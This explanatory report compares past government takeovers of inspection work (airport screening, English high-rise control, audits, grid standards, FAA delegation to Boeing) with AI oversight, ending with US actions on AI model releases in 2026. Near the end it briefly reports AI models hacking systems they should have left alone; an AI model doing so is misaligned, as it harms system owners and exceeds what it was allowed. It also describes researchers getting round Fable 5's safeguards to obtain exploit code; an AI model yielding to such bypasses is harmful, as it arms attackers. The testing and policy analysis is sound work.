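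The dispute over whether federal or private screeners cost less went on for years. The TSA's first comparison found federal screeners cheaper, but GAO found in 2009 that it had left out some of their costs to the government. After corrections, the TSA estimated in 2011 that private screening cost 3% more. HSToday's *House Committee Report Disputes TSA Findings On Private Airport Screening* (2011) reports that a House committee reached the opposite conclusion that year by comparing Los Angeles, which had federal screeners, with San Francisco, which had private ones. In a later report, GAO still found the TSA's estimates unreliable.

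The government had kept a comparison group but made little use of it. As late as 2012 the TSA did not track the performance of private screeners separately. It agreed to start doing so, and Grover (2014), in *Screening Partnership Program*, told Congress that the TSA's monitoring had improved. In 2011 the TSA stopped admitting airports to the programme unless they could show a "clear and substantial advantage", and in 2012 Congress made joining easier again. When an official discussed the programme with GAO some years later, 21 of about 450 airports had private screeners, and most of those 21 were small.

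To take over airport screening, the US government first passed a law with a fixed deadline, then hired the screeners, and only later acquired the scanners and the ability to manage contracts. The TSA showed that a government can replace a very large workforce in a year if it will pay several times the expected price. There is much less evidence that this improved weapons detection.

### High-rise building control in England

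From the 1980s, a developer in England could have either the local council or a private company, known as an approved inspector, check that a building met the regulations. Councils and companies competed for this work, which gave both a reason to be lenient with the developers who paid them.

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in London spread through combustible cladding and killed 72 people. The council's inspectors, not a private company, had been responsible for inspecting the tower's refurbishment, so replacing private inspectors with public ones would not in itself have prevented the fire. The case for reform rested on the wider problem that developers could choose their inspector, and on doubts that either kind of inspector had the expertise for tall buildings.

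The Building Safety Act 2022 removed developers' choice of inspector for "higher-risk" buildings, mainly blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall. A new body, the Building Safety Regulator, became responsible for all of them in October 2023. Developers now need its permission before construction starts ("gateway 2") and again before residents move in ("gateway 3"). Building without approval is illegal, so this is a full licensing system. The regulator has 12 weeks to decide on a new building at gateway 2, and it charges applicants for its work.

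In August 2025 the median time for a new building was 43 weeks rather than 12, and the regulator approved only 39% of applications, Housing Today (2026) reports. For each application, the regulator originally assembled a separate team of specialists, many of whom worked for councils, fire services or private firms. This required scarce people with other jobs to work on the same case at the same time, and a huge backlog built up.

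Applicants contributed to the delays. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) states that well-prepared applications go through about 50% faster than poor ones, and that applicants' slow replies to its questions also cause delays. The regulator has an interest in blaming applicants. The high rejection rate in 2025 is consistent with its explanation, but it could also mean that the regulator had not made its requirements clear.

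The law's scope added to the regulator's workload because it covered alterations inside existing towers as well as new buildings. Of the 403 gateway 2 decisions that the regulator made in the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, 218 concerned internal refurbishments and only 42 concerned new buildings or conversions. Refurbishments took up time that officials could have spent examining the structure of new towers.

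The regulator began to fix its approval process in August 2025 by sending new applications to a central "Innovation Unit" instead of the separate teams. It later tried assessing applications in batches, and in April 2026 it introduced a plan to speed up work on dangerous cladding and other external defects. In Roofing Today's *Gateway 2 approvals gain momentum*, its acting chief executive, Charlie Pugsley, attributed the progress to a larger technical workforce and earlier contact with applicants.

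The regulator also cleared most of its older cases, which it counted separately from the unit's. Excluding some left over from the previous system, these fell from 91 at the start of October 2025 to 29 in late January and two by the end of March 2026, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data November 2025 to January 2026* (2026) and its release for January to March. By August 2026 the median time for new buildings had fallen to 22 weeks and the approval rate had risen to 91%, according to a comparison with a year earlier in Sims (2026), *"Gateway 2 approvals rise to 82%" reports Building Safety Regulator*. In the 12 weeks to 1 November the regulator approved 40 of 42 applications for new buildings and conversions, with a median time of 20 weeks, which is less than half the earlier wait but still eight weeks over the legal limit.

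The number of undecided applications has not fallen. The regulator had 183 live cases for new buildings and conversions at the start of November 2026, compared with 152 about a year before. Much of the increase is probably due to a new tax on development, the Building Safety Levy, which took effect on 1 October. Developers rushed to apply before then, submitting 64 applications in September, compared with 17 in July.

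The approval rate is harder to interpret than the waiting time. It may have risen because developers now submit better plans, but the regulator has also made more use of "approval with requirements", which lets a project go ahead while the developer settles some remaining points. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building Control Approval application data* (2025) reports that many of the approvals in November 2025 were of this kind. Approvals in 2026 may therefore not be comparable with those in 2024.

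None of these figures measures safety. As of November 2026, no new building that had passed gateway 2 had reached its final assessment at gateway 3, and the regulator had not yet published data on enforcement. The delays may have made some people less safe for a while, because the regulator also has to approve the replacement of dangerous cladding. The median wait for repairs to existing buildings was 32 weeks, and the regulator's 292 live repair cases covered 23,479 homes, many of them presumably occupied.

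In England, Parliament made approval compulsory before the regulator had enough specialists or a workable way to organise them. The steamboat inspectors had similarly little time to prepare, but they could give each boiler the same standard test, whereas each tower needed a fresh judgment on its structure, fire safety and materials. An AI licensing authority could make the same two mistakes as England. If it had to approve every change to a model, small updates could take up most of its time, and a developer that had found a dangerous fault might have to wait for permission to fix it.

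### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Steamboat technology was changing slowly by the time the government learned to inspect it. Langlois and colleagues cite the historian Louis Hunter's judgment that the standard engine on the western rivers had reached its developed form by the end of the 1830s. An experiment from 1836 was therefore still useful to an inspector in 1853. But if Congress took 16 years to turn AI evaluators' findings into a working agency, the models they had tested would be gone long before the agency started work.

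Inspectors also knew what a boiler had to withstand. If it held at 165 pounds per square inch, they had good reason to let it run at 110. No AI test gives a comparable safety margin, and OpenAI treats its measurements only as lower bounds. An AI agency might therefore look more like the English regulator, with experts arguing over each case, than like the steamboat inspectors, who tested boilers with pumps.

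The supply of staff also differs. Steamboat inspectors came from a trade that already employed captains and engineers, and the 1852 Act did not require them to work full time. The TSA needed tens of thousands of people, but it could train most of them for the job. Neither approach would probably produce someone who can judge whether a model would help an expert make a new pathogen. England's situation is more similar to AI oversight, because its regulator had to compete for a small number of specialists. But an AI agency would need far fewer people than the TSA, so it could afford to pay each of them much more.

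The most worrying difference is that a government would find it harder to tell whether its AI inspectors were failing. Boiler explosions were loud and public, so the supervising inspectors could count them each year to see whether the law was working. Some of the AI harms that governments fear most have not happened yet, and a single one could be far worse than any boiler explosion, so a government cannot wait for enough of them to calculate a rate.

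The TSA has a partial solution. Successful attacks on aircraft are also too rare to count, so the agency shows its screeners fake X-ray images of threats and measures how many they catch. A government could test a developer's safety filter the same way, by sending it dangerous requests that look like ordinary traffic. If the filter blocked 180 out of 200, the government would estimate that it catches 90% of such requests, and could repeat the test after every update. The government would first need experts who could write requests as cunning as a real attacker's, because an easy set would make a weak filter look good.

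## What happened when governments took charge of industry bodies and delegated testing?

A government can take charge of checks without employing the people who carry them out. Congress did this for company audits in 2002 and for the electricity grid in 2005. Private firms and industry bodies still did most of the checking, but federal regulators gained power over the rules and the penalties. In aircraft certification, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had been moving the other way, letting Boeing's employees do more and more of the agency's own work. The FAA took some of that work back after two crashes killed 346 people.

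These arrangements need far fewer officials than the takeover of airport screening did. That makes them attractive for AI, because few people can test a model well. How well the arrangements worked depended heavily on what the supervising officials could find out for themselves.

### Company audits

Every public company in the United States must hire an accounting firm to audit its accounts, which means checking whether they give a fair picture of the business. The company pays the auditor, so an auditor who asks awkward questions risks losing a client. For about 25 years the profession relied on peer review, in which audit firms inspected one another every few years. A Public Oversight Board oversaw this but could not punish anyone. In 2001 Deloitte reviewed its rival Arthur Andersen and approved Andersen's quality controls, at about the time that Enron, one of Andersen's biggest clients,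 was collapsing.

Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after years of hiding its debts. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted that it had disguised billions of dollars of running costs as investments. By then the Public Oversight Board had voted to abolish itself. According to the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, it did so because the auditing profession had manoeuvred to keep regulating itself, with help from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The institute wrote this in a letter opposing the abolition of the board's successor, so it had a reason to make the old system look bad.

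That successor is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. It is legally a private non-profit corporation, but the SEC appoints its five members and must approve its standards and budget, according to Thomson Reuters. A levy on public companies and broker-dealers funds the board, according to CFO Dive. It therefore does not depend on fees from the firms it inspects or on annual funding from Congress. It can also pay more than the civil service, which helped it recruit experienced auditors.

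The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit public companies. Its inspectors pick a sample of a firm's audits, read the working papers and judge whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. They inspect firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. The government can therefore monitor auditors but cannot do the audits itself. It did not need to do them when Andersen collapsed in 2002, because other accounting firms took on Andersen's clients.

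Several studies suggest that the inspections improved audits. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC clients left the market after the Act. Compared with the auditors that stayed, they were more likely to have avoided peer review or broken the PCAOB's rules, and reviewers and inspectors had criticised them more severely. Their former clients then became more likely to receive a "going concern" opinion, a warning that a company may not survive the coming year. Auditors dislike giving this warning because it upsets the client, so researchers treat it as a sign of independence. But the new auditors may have been more cautious because of the scandals, and the Act changed many other things at the same time.

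Foreign auditors offer a better comparison, because some governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. Foreign companies that list their shares in the United States also need auditors who are subject to PCAOB inspection. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors in countries that allowed inspections with those in countries that refused, and found no observable difference between them before the inspection regime began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern opinions and reported serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls more often, and their clients manipulated earnings less. This was true whether or not a country had its own audit regulator. Lamoreaux measured whether the PCAOB could inspect an auditor, so the mere prospect of a visit may explain some of the effect. Countries that kept inspectors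 out might also have changed in other ways over the same years.

The inspections also seem to have given investors more faith in companies' figures. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used the fact that the inspections began to affect different companies at different times. They found that share prices reacted more strongly to surprising earnings once a company's auditor came under the regime.

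None of this protected the PCAOB from politics. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work to the SEC within a year of taking effect, according to Accounting Today's *House tax bill includes provision eliminating PCAOB*. The bill would also have ended the levy. The SEC asked for an extra $100 million to absorb the work, although the PCAOB was then spending about $400 million a year. Erica Williams, the PCAOB's chair at the time, warned that inspections could be disrupted for years while the SEC set up a new programme, CFO Dive reports. She was defending her own organisation, but the English building regulator's first two years make her warning plausible.

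The plan failed in June 2025 because it broke the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions that are not mainly about the budget out of a type of bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority (Bramwell, 2025, *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*).

The PCAOB has shrunk anyway. After a change of leadership, it cut its 2026 budget by 9% to $362.1 million and its board members' pay by about half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined plans to revamp its inspections. In August 2026 the PCAOB was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). Its 2027 budget is $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves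 five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), about 12% less than in 2025 before adjusting for inflation.

Meanwhile, the six largest firms did better in their annual inspections, according to *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026). This could mean that audits have improved or that inspectors have become less demanding. If a government funded AI testers through a levy on developers, the testers would avoid the yearly budget fight in Congress, but whoever appoints their leaders and approves their budget could still weaken them without changing the law.

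### Electricity reliability

American and Canadian power companies share interconnected grids, so a mistake by one company can cut off customers hundreds of miles away. After a big blackout in 1965, the industry set up a council to write standards for running the grid. Its successor is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Until 2007 the standards were voluntary for US power companies, and NERC could not fine a company that ignored them.

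FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, ignored NERC's standards and let trees grow too close to its high-voltage lines. On 14 August 2003 several of these lines sagged into the trees and shut off. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed earlier that afternoon, and for more than an hour the operators did not realise how serious the problem was. The failure spread across the region, and about 50 million people lost power. A US-Canadian task force found several violations of the standards. Its first recommendation was to make them mandatory, with penalties for violations.

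NERC itself had wanted this since the late 1990s, but Congress kept putting the proposal into larger energy bills that failed. Congress passed it in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Act told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one organisation to develop and enforce the standards, and in 2006 FERC chose NERC. The first 83 standards became binding in June 2007, nearly four years after the blackout.

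Industry specialists still draft each standard, and power companies and other interested groups vote on it. FERC can approve the standard or send it back. It can also order NERC to produce a standard on a particular problem, but it cannot write one itself. NERC and a handful of regional bodies audit the companies and propose fines, which the new regime originally capped at $1 million per violation per day. FERC can review those fines, and it can investigate and fine companies on its own initiative. Electricity customers pay for the system through their bills.

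FERC took over the authority but very little of the work. It did not have to learn how far a tree should stand from a high-voltage line, because NERC already had a standard and people who understood it. FERC only needed enough specialists to recognise a bad standard and the power to reject it.

The weakness is that companies help write the rules they must obey. In February 2011, cold weather shut down many power plants in Texas and the Southwest. FERC and NERC staff recommended better winter preparation, but the industry got only voluntary guidance. Ten years later, a worse freeze left millions of Texans without power and killed more than 200 people. FERC approved the first binding requirements for cold weather that August.

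FERC can move faster when it uses its power to demand a standard. After gunmen damaged a large substation in California in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard, and NERC met the deadline. FERC had the same legal power over winter preparation for the ten years between the two freezes.

It is hard to say how much safer the binding standards have made the grid. Blackouts as large as the one in 2003 were already rare, so a decade without one proves little. Researchers also can't make a comparison like Lamoreaux's, because the standards became binding across the mainland United States at the same time.

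### Aircraft certification

Before an airliner can carry passengers in the United States, the FAA must certify its design. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has let qualified people in the industry do some checks on its behalf. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which gives this authority to a unit inside a company. Boeing employs the members of its unit, but they represent the FAA when they do certification work.

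The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work so its own engineers could concentrate on new or critical systems. With the 737 MAX, a new version of a 1960s airliner, it delegated more than that. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

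Delegation on this scale had seemed to work. US airlines had only one passenger fatality between 2010 and 2018, and the FAA's acting head still cited that record after both crashes. Other countries' regulators delegate too, because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued that the good safety record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

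Both crashes involved MCAS, new flight control software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes from earlier 737s, and Boeing did not include MCAS, so the FAA paid it little attention. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, explains that Boeing later extended MCAS to also operate at lower speeds, in normal flight. The FAA's test pilots knew about this, and Boeing mentioned it in briefings but played down its importance. Key FAA staff did not understand when the software would activate or what might happen if it did so repeatedly by mistake.

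The FAA began asking detailed questions only after the first crash, in October 2018. Its staff then concluded that even an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from the safety assessment Boeing had supplied. Managers were still reviewing that finding when the second aircraft crashed in March 2019.

AI developers also release new versions of existing models, often several in a year. A government that lets them decide which changes need a new test would rely on the same kind of judgment that failed here.

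Gates reports that the FAA's Boeing office had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers, to supervise 1,500 Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, or about one official for every 32 delegates. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found in February 2021 that the office's engineers struggled to combine certification with oversight, and that the FAA had not yet begun to base its oversight of Boeing's unit on risk.

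Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. In at least two cases, the FAA's own specialists raised safety concerns but senior managers sided with Boeing. One case involved the 737 MAX's rudder cables, and the other involved lightning protection on the 787, a larger Boeing airliner. The Senate Commerce Committee also described engineers with technical expertise whose warnings went unheeded. Hiring more specialists would not have helped in these cases unless managers had been willing to back them.

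Boeing's delegates had conflicting loyalties as well. In Boeing's 2016 survey of them, 39% reported "undue pressure". The Senate Commerce Committee heard from Mr Kucera, who had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while preparing them to pass the same tests. Penalties did little to change such incentives. In 2015 Boeing settled 13 FAA enforcement cases and investigations by paying $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if it broke the agreement. It made over $80 billion in gross profits during the period when most of the violations took place.

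Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and the assumptions behind them. The FAA approves the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them risk penalties. The FAA must also examine assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain critical design decisions. The Act authorised money for more specialists but let the FAA continue delegating work to manufacturers.

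An expert panel created by the Act later found that delegation still had some of its old faults. Some of Boeing's roughly 1,000 delegated staff did not clearly understand their role and feared retaliation if they spoke up, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*.

The FAA had already taken back the task of issuing airworthiness certificates for some Boeing aircraft. It stopped letting Boeing issue them for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, the latter because of production defects. FAA inspectors then had to sign off each finished aircraft. At 42 aircraft a month, Boeing's rate in late 2026, that is about 500 certificates a year for the 737 MAX alone. The FAA did not say how many inspectors this took, but when it began returning the task to Boeing, it said this would give inspectors more time to watch the aircraft being built.

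In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Mechanics at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for repairs and not properly refitted the four bolts meant to secure it. The aircraft was a few months old, so its certificate must have come from the FAA, not Boeing. The FAA had taken back the final check, but that did not make up for poor checks earlier on. That October the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that those processes were not effective.

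The FAA started to return the authority to issue certificates to Boeing on 29 September 2025. For some aircraft, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks, according to the FAA (2025). After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported that production quality was comparable whoever issued the certificate. Boeing regained full authority for both aircraft on 20 July 2026.

Having the FAA and Boeing certify aircraft in alternate weeks was a sensible way to compare them, and neither the TSA nor the English building regulator tried anything similar before taking over. But eight months is too short to detect rare faults. At 42 a month, Boeing would build 336 of its 737 MAXs in that time. Suppose it certified half of them, and one aircraft in 500 had a serious hidden fault. The chance that none of the 168 aircraft Boeing certified had the fault would be 0.998^168, or about 71%. The two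 sets of results would probably look alike even if Boeing's staff were much worse at spotting such faults. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Doubts about production continued after the handover. In November 2026 the FAA ordered inspections of 787s because records of some production checks were missing, raising concern that lightning could ignite a fuel tank (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*). The same month, the inspector general opened a new audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News, 2026, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*). One reason for the audit was an earlier finding that FAA inspectors had not ensured that suppliers checked the first examples of new parts.

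### Who writes, tests, pays and steps in

| | Company audits | Electricity grid | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The PCAOB, with SEC approval | The industry through NERC, with FERC approval | The FAA |
| Who tests | Private firms audit companies, and the PCAOB inspects samples of their work | NERC and regional bodies audit power companies | Mostly the manufacturer's employees on the FAA's behalf, with FAA review |
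| Who pays for the testing | Companies pay auditors, and a levy funds the PCAOB | Electricity customers, through their bills | The manufacturer pays its delegates, and the government pays FAA staff |
| Who can step in | The SEC can replace the PCAOB's members and discipline auditors itself | FERC can demand a new standard and fine companies itself | The FAA can withdraw a delegated task and do it itself |

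The FAA has the strongest formal powers, since it writes the rules and can take back a delegated task at any time. Yet its supervision of the 737 MAX failed badly, because the testers worked for Boeing, which wanted to pass the tests, and the officials overseeing them did not understand a critical system. FERC has much weaker control over the rules, but the people who audit a power company do not work for that company.

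Of the three cases, the PCAOB has the inspectors who are most independent of the firms they check, and the best evidence that inspectors made a difference. Its inspectors also have an easier job than aircraft engineers, because an audit leaves a paper trail that another experienced auditor can read, and accounting rules change slowly. An AI version of the PCAOB would probably need to run some tests itself as well as review developers' files, because a developer's files contain nothing about dangers the developer never tested for.

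NERC's model would suit AI only if the industry already had good standards to make binding. When Congress acted in 2005, engineers had been running large grids for decades and broadly agreed on how to do it. AI developers do not yet agree on which tests show that a model is safe, and a standard they vote on could require only what the least careful of them already does. FERC's power to send a standard back, or to demand a new one by a fixed date, would therefore matter even more for AI.

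### Why a delegated test is hard to take back

Officials who spend years reading summaries of other people's tests gradually lose the ability to run one, and new recruits never acquire it. Meanwhile, the manufacturer's staff gain experience with every new design. They also hold the test data, the simulators and the knowledge of why earlier engineers made their choices. Each round of delegation therefore makes the governor's dilemma worse.

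The agency also needs specialists to decide which tasks to take back. The FAA could not have reclaimed the safety assessment of MCAS in 2016 without first realising that it mattered. It did reclaim the job of issuing certificates for finished aircraft, which was relatively easy to identify and staff because its inspectors already knew how to examine an aircraft. To take back the analysis of new flight software, the FAA would have needed people who understood both the software and how pilots behave when it goes wrong.

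Rebuilding is slow because experts have to train the newcomers. Suppose an agency needs 100 specialists, training takes two years, and each specialist can train one recruit at a time. An agency with 25 specialists left will have 50 after two years and 100 after four. An agency with only five left will have 80 after eight years and will pass 100 in year ten. This invented example leaves out resignations, which would lengthen both periods, and assumes that specialists can train recruits while doing their normal work.

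Hiring experienced people from the manufacturer is quicker, but the agency has to match their pay, and the new hires may miss the same faults as their former colleagues. The agency also has to keep up its other work while it rebuilds. The FAA's inspectors had to sign certificates for the aircraft Boeing was building every week, which left them less time on the factory floor, where mistakes like the badly fitted panel happen. Refusing to sign would have held up airlines and their passengers. An agency under this pressure will be tempted to hand the task back as soon as the figures look acceptable.

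A government could avoid much of this trouble by doing some tests of every type itself. If the FAA had kept, say, a random one in ten of each kind of safety assessment, some of its engineers would have stayed in practice and it would have had results to compare with Boeing's. Most governments that want to oversee AI start from a worse position than the FAA did, because developers have done nearly all the testing from the beginning and governments have few specialists of their own.

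## How did the United States government come to decide on AI model releases in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of a third. Congress had passed no law for licensing AI models, and an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June stated that it did not authorise licensing. Officials improvised most of the steps that followed.

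President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required developers to report large training runs and safety tests. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) recall in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the new administration called the testing requirement overly burdensome. After the revocation, the federal government could examine a model before its release only if the developer agreed.

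### Voluntary testing and the Mythos model

The US AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and on 5 May 2026 it signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department also renegotiated the two older agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The new agreements let CAISI test a model before and after release, and developers may supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

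CAISI could not compel anyone to sign a testing agreement, and an agreement gave it no power over the model's release. The original agreements did not make the testing transparent to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI's leadership was also unsettled, with Chris Fall becoming director after his predecessor, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job within four days.

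By then Anthropic had given officials a reason to want more. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so they could repair their systems first. Anthropic made this decision alone, and a company with different priorities could have released a similar model to everyone.

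The White House drafted an executive order in response. Under the draft, the government would have previewed powerful models for up to 90 days before a developer's partners received them, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The White House invited the leaders of five companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May, but Trump called it off about three hours beforehand, saying he worried the order would weaken America's lead in AI. According to Fortune (2026), his former AI adviser David Sacks had phoned him to object, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop AI. OpenAI reportedly supported the draft. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out that the draft disclaimed any mandatory authority, so companies could in theory have ignored it.

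### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), twelve days later. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners.

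Sacks supported this version. *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, from the conservative media site NewsBusters, quotes his argument that the cut from 90 days to 30 lets companies take part "without delaying new model releases". That depends on how early a model is ready for testing. A developer that finishes its safeguards a week before launch can give the government 30 days to test the model, but at most a week to test it with the finished safeguards.

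The order has other gaps. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model or provide new funding, and that a review may miss risks if it is too short or if major developers don't take part. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not meet the threshold.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This does not stop an agency from using a power it already has, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing authority. The order gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role in the new framework, but ten days later Commerce used its powers over exports to impose a licence requirement.

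### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private groups helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

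Researchers at Amazon then found a way round those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon raised its concerns with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026).

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*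 (2026). He also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Commerce often sends such private letters to companies that export chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute to see when it would stop responding. His access ended at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

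The two sides gave different accounts of why this happened. According to Digital Today, a government official said Anthropic had refused to fix the vulnerabilities. Sacks said its chief executive had rejected requests to fix them or halt the model. Anthropic said in a statement that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. The company added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested, including some much weaker ones, could do the same exploit task.

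If Anthropic's comparison is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from attackers. But the company had a strong interest in playing down the flaw, and the government may have had intelligence it could not share. Other agencies did not review the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order did not need such a review, S&P Global (2026) reports.

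On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after they had been in place for 18 days, and Fable 5 went back on general sale the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks (ways to bypass those safeguards), and computing power for government testing.

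### The staggered launch of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to make sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

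The limited preview began on 26 June. Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to The Decoder. OpenAI said that in practice it shared names and the government gave feedback. The company had already concluded that the model fell short of the "critical" tier for cyber risk in its own framework, because in tests on two web browsers the model found bugs but did not produce a complete working attack. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI agreed to the delay but objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", because it keeps new tools from the people who defend computer systems as well as from attackers.

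CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source said the administration had given the company a "green light", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The government did not publish the results of the extra tests, or what result would have led it to ask for a longer delay.

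### The secret framework and the Super Intelligence Force

Both companies said they wanted a repeatable process, which Executive Order 14409 was supposed to provide by 1 August. The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary framework was final, but it did not release the document or disclose the metrics or start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

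One detail that did emerge was an exemption for lower-cost "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The exemption may be reasonable if those models are far behind the frontier. If they catch up, it would be a serious gap, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, asked which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain because UK AISI also tests American models before launch. If the US government had insisted on testing Fable 5 first, UK AISI would have had less time to find faults, and the two bodies could not have checked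 each other's work before the release.

In July Willison wrote about an "accidental cyberattack" by OpenAI on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It was one of several incidents that summer in which AI models hacked systems they should have left alone. A benchmark of cyber capability measures how well a model can attack a system when asked, but not whether it will attack one without being asked, so a model could pass through the new framework without anyone in government examining this risk.

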